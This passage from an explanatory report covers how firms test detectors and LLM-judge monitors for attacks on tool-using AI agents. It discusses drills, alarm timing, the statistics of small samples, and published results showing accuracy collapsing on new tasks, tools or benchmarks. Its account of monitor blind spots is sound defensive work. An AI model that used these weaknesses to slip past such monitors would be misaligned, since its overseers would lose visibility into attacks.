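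A drill can also measure whether the alarm sounded before the attack was complete. Suppose 24 of 30 drills raised an alarm, but nine of those alarms came after the last part of the attack. The detector then detected 80% of the attacks but gave a useful warning in only 15 cases, or 50%. Azarafrooz likewise designed CSTM-Bench's main recall measure to count only detections made before the attack reaches its goal. The firm should also record which part triggered each alarm, because an alert after the third part leaves more time to act than one after the fifth.

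Drills can also test the audit trail itself, because each planted action should appear in two independent logs. Ordinary actions should too, and they are far more numerous. Suppose that over a quarter the gateway recorded 950 payee changes, the payee system recorded 980, and 931 appear in both logs. Together the logs contain 999 different changes. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, estimates the true total as 950 × 980 / 931 = 1,000, so about one change is missing from both logs. This estimate assumes that the two logs miss changes independently. If both fail during the same power cut, the number of changes missing from both will be higher than estimated.

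The last measure is how long a reconstruction takes. An investigator who didn't plan the drill receives only the final bad action, such as a test payment to the wrong account. Timing ends when the investigator has named the document that caused the action and listed the other sessions that read it. The firm should note how much of that time was spent waiting for access or decryption keys, since better search software won't shorten the wait. It should also check the answer against the drill's plan, because a fast reconstruction that names the wrong document is worse than a slow, correct one.

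### How much thirty drills can establish

If the detector finds the attack in all 30 drills, its true miss rate could still be close to 10%. A detector that misses 10% of attacks has a 4% chance of passing 30 independent drills (0.9³⁰). The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the true failure rate, at 95% confidence, after n tests without a failure. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes 60 drills without a miss, and showing that it is below 1% takes 300. If the detector misses the attack in one of 30 drills, the upper limit rises to about 15%.

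The drills also have to be independent and similar enough to count together. Running the same script thirty times is closer to one test than to thirty. If the firm runs six drills at each of five speeds and the detector catches them all, the miss rate at any one speed could still be as high as 39%. (The rule of three would give 50%, but it is too rough for a sample of six.) No number of successful drills can show how the detector would handle an attack that nobody at the firm has imagined.

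The same rule applies to false alarms, where the required samples are much larger. A vendor whose detector raised no false alarms on 300 harmless histories has shown only that the rate is below about 1%. In a population of 100,000, that could mean 1,000 false alarms. A firm already has plenty of harmless histories, because nearly all of its users are innocent. The share of users that the detector flags is therefore close to its false-alarm rate.

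### Why published accuracy may not carry over

A test can also overstate a detector's performance if the test sessions resemble the training sessions too closely. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured this with a detector for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The detector classifies whole sessions after they end. One version uses only metadata, such as the tool's name and the length of its response, while another converts the content of each tool call and response into embeddings.

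The main dataset had 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacks, based on 80 tasks. Zavrak first divided the sessions at random, so that the same tasks appeared in both training and testing. Zavrak then repeated the test with no task in common:

| What the detector reads | AUC, sessions split at random | AUC, tasks kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

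Agents use different tools for different tasks, and the metadata detector had largely learned which tools went with which task. Only the second column estimates its accuracy when an agent gets new work. The content detector also lost accuracy but remained useful. A firm that deletes or encrypts content before its detector can read it may therefore have to accept accuracy closer to 0.64.

The harmless sessions in a test matter as much as the split. Zavrak trained and tested a similar content detector on three datasets:

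| Dataset | Harmless sessions | Split | AUC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | 605 | Separate tasks | 0.917 | 10.7% |
| ATBench | 502 | Random | 0.762 | 26.4% |
| Both, plus a third source of harmless sessions | 1,939 | Random | 0.971 | 9.8% |

The detector did best on the combined dataset, but 832 of that dataset's harmless sessions came from a different agent framework that supplied no attacks. The detector could have scored well partly by recognising that framework's style. Zavrak acknowledges this and doesn't claim that adding sources improves detection. RAS-Eval has a related problem, because its harmless sessions came from eight models and all its attacks from one. ATBench is harder for other reasons too, including shorter sessions and subtler attacks.

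Abbasi and colleagues varied the harmless sessions while keeping the detector, threshold and attacks the same. When 2% of sessions were attacks, precision was 11.7% with ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% when the harmless sessions were all deliberately difficult. A firm comparing two products therefore needs to know what the harmless sessions in each test contained. For instance, conference planners who make unusual payments may cause far more false alarms than staff who only summarise documents.

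New tools and new data caused larger failures. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from that detector, its false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%. Detectors trained on one benchmark did no better than chance on another, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of them reached an AUC of 0.996 when the researchers trained it on the second benchmark instead, but much of that score came from a handful of fixed attack phrases that appeared in almost every successful attack and in no harmless session.

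AlignmentCheck, a monitor that needed no training on either benchmark, did better. It uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, and its AUC on the second benchmark was 0.93. But its alarms were still unreliable. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on one benchmark and 31.3% on the other.

A firm should measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic before relying on a detector, and again after any change of model or tools. Resetting the threshold will bring alerts back to a number analysts can handle, but it can't restore the detector's ability to tell attacks from ordinary work. In one test by Abbasi and colleagues, a detector with a reset threshold found only 12% to 27% of attacks. A firm using such a detector would see a normal number of alerts and wouldn't know it was missing attacks unless it also reran its attack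 drills.
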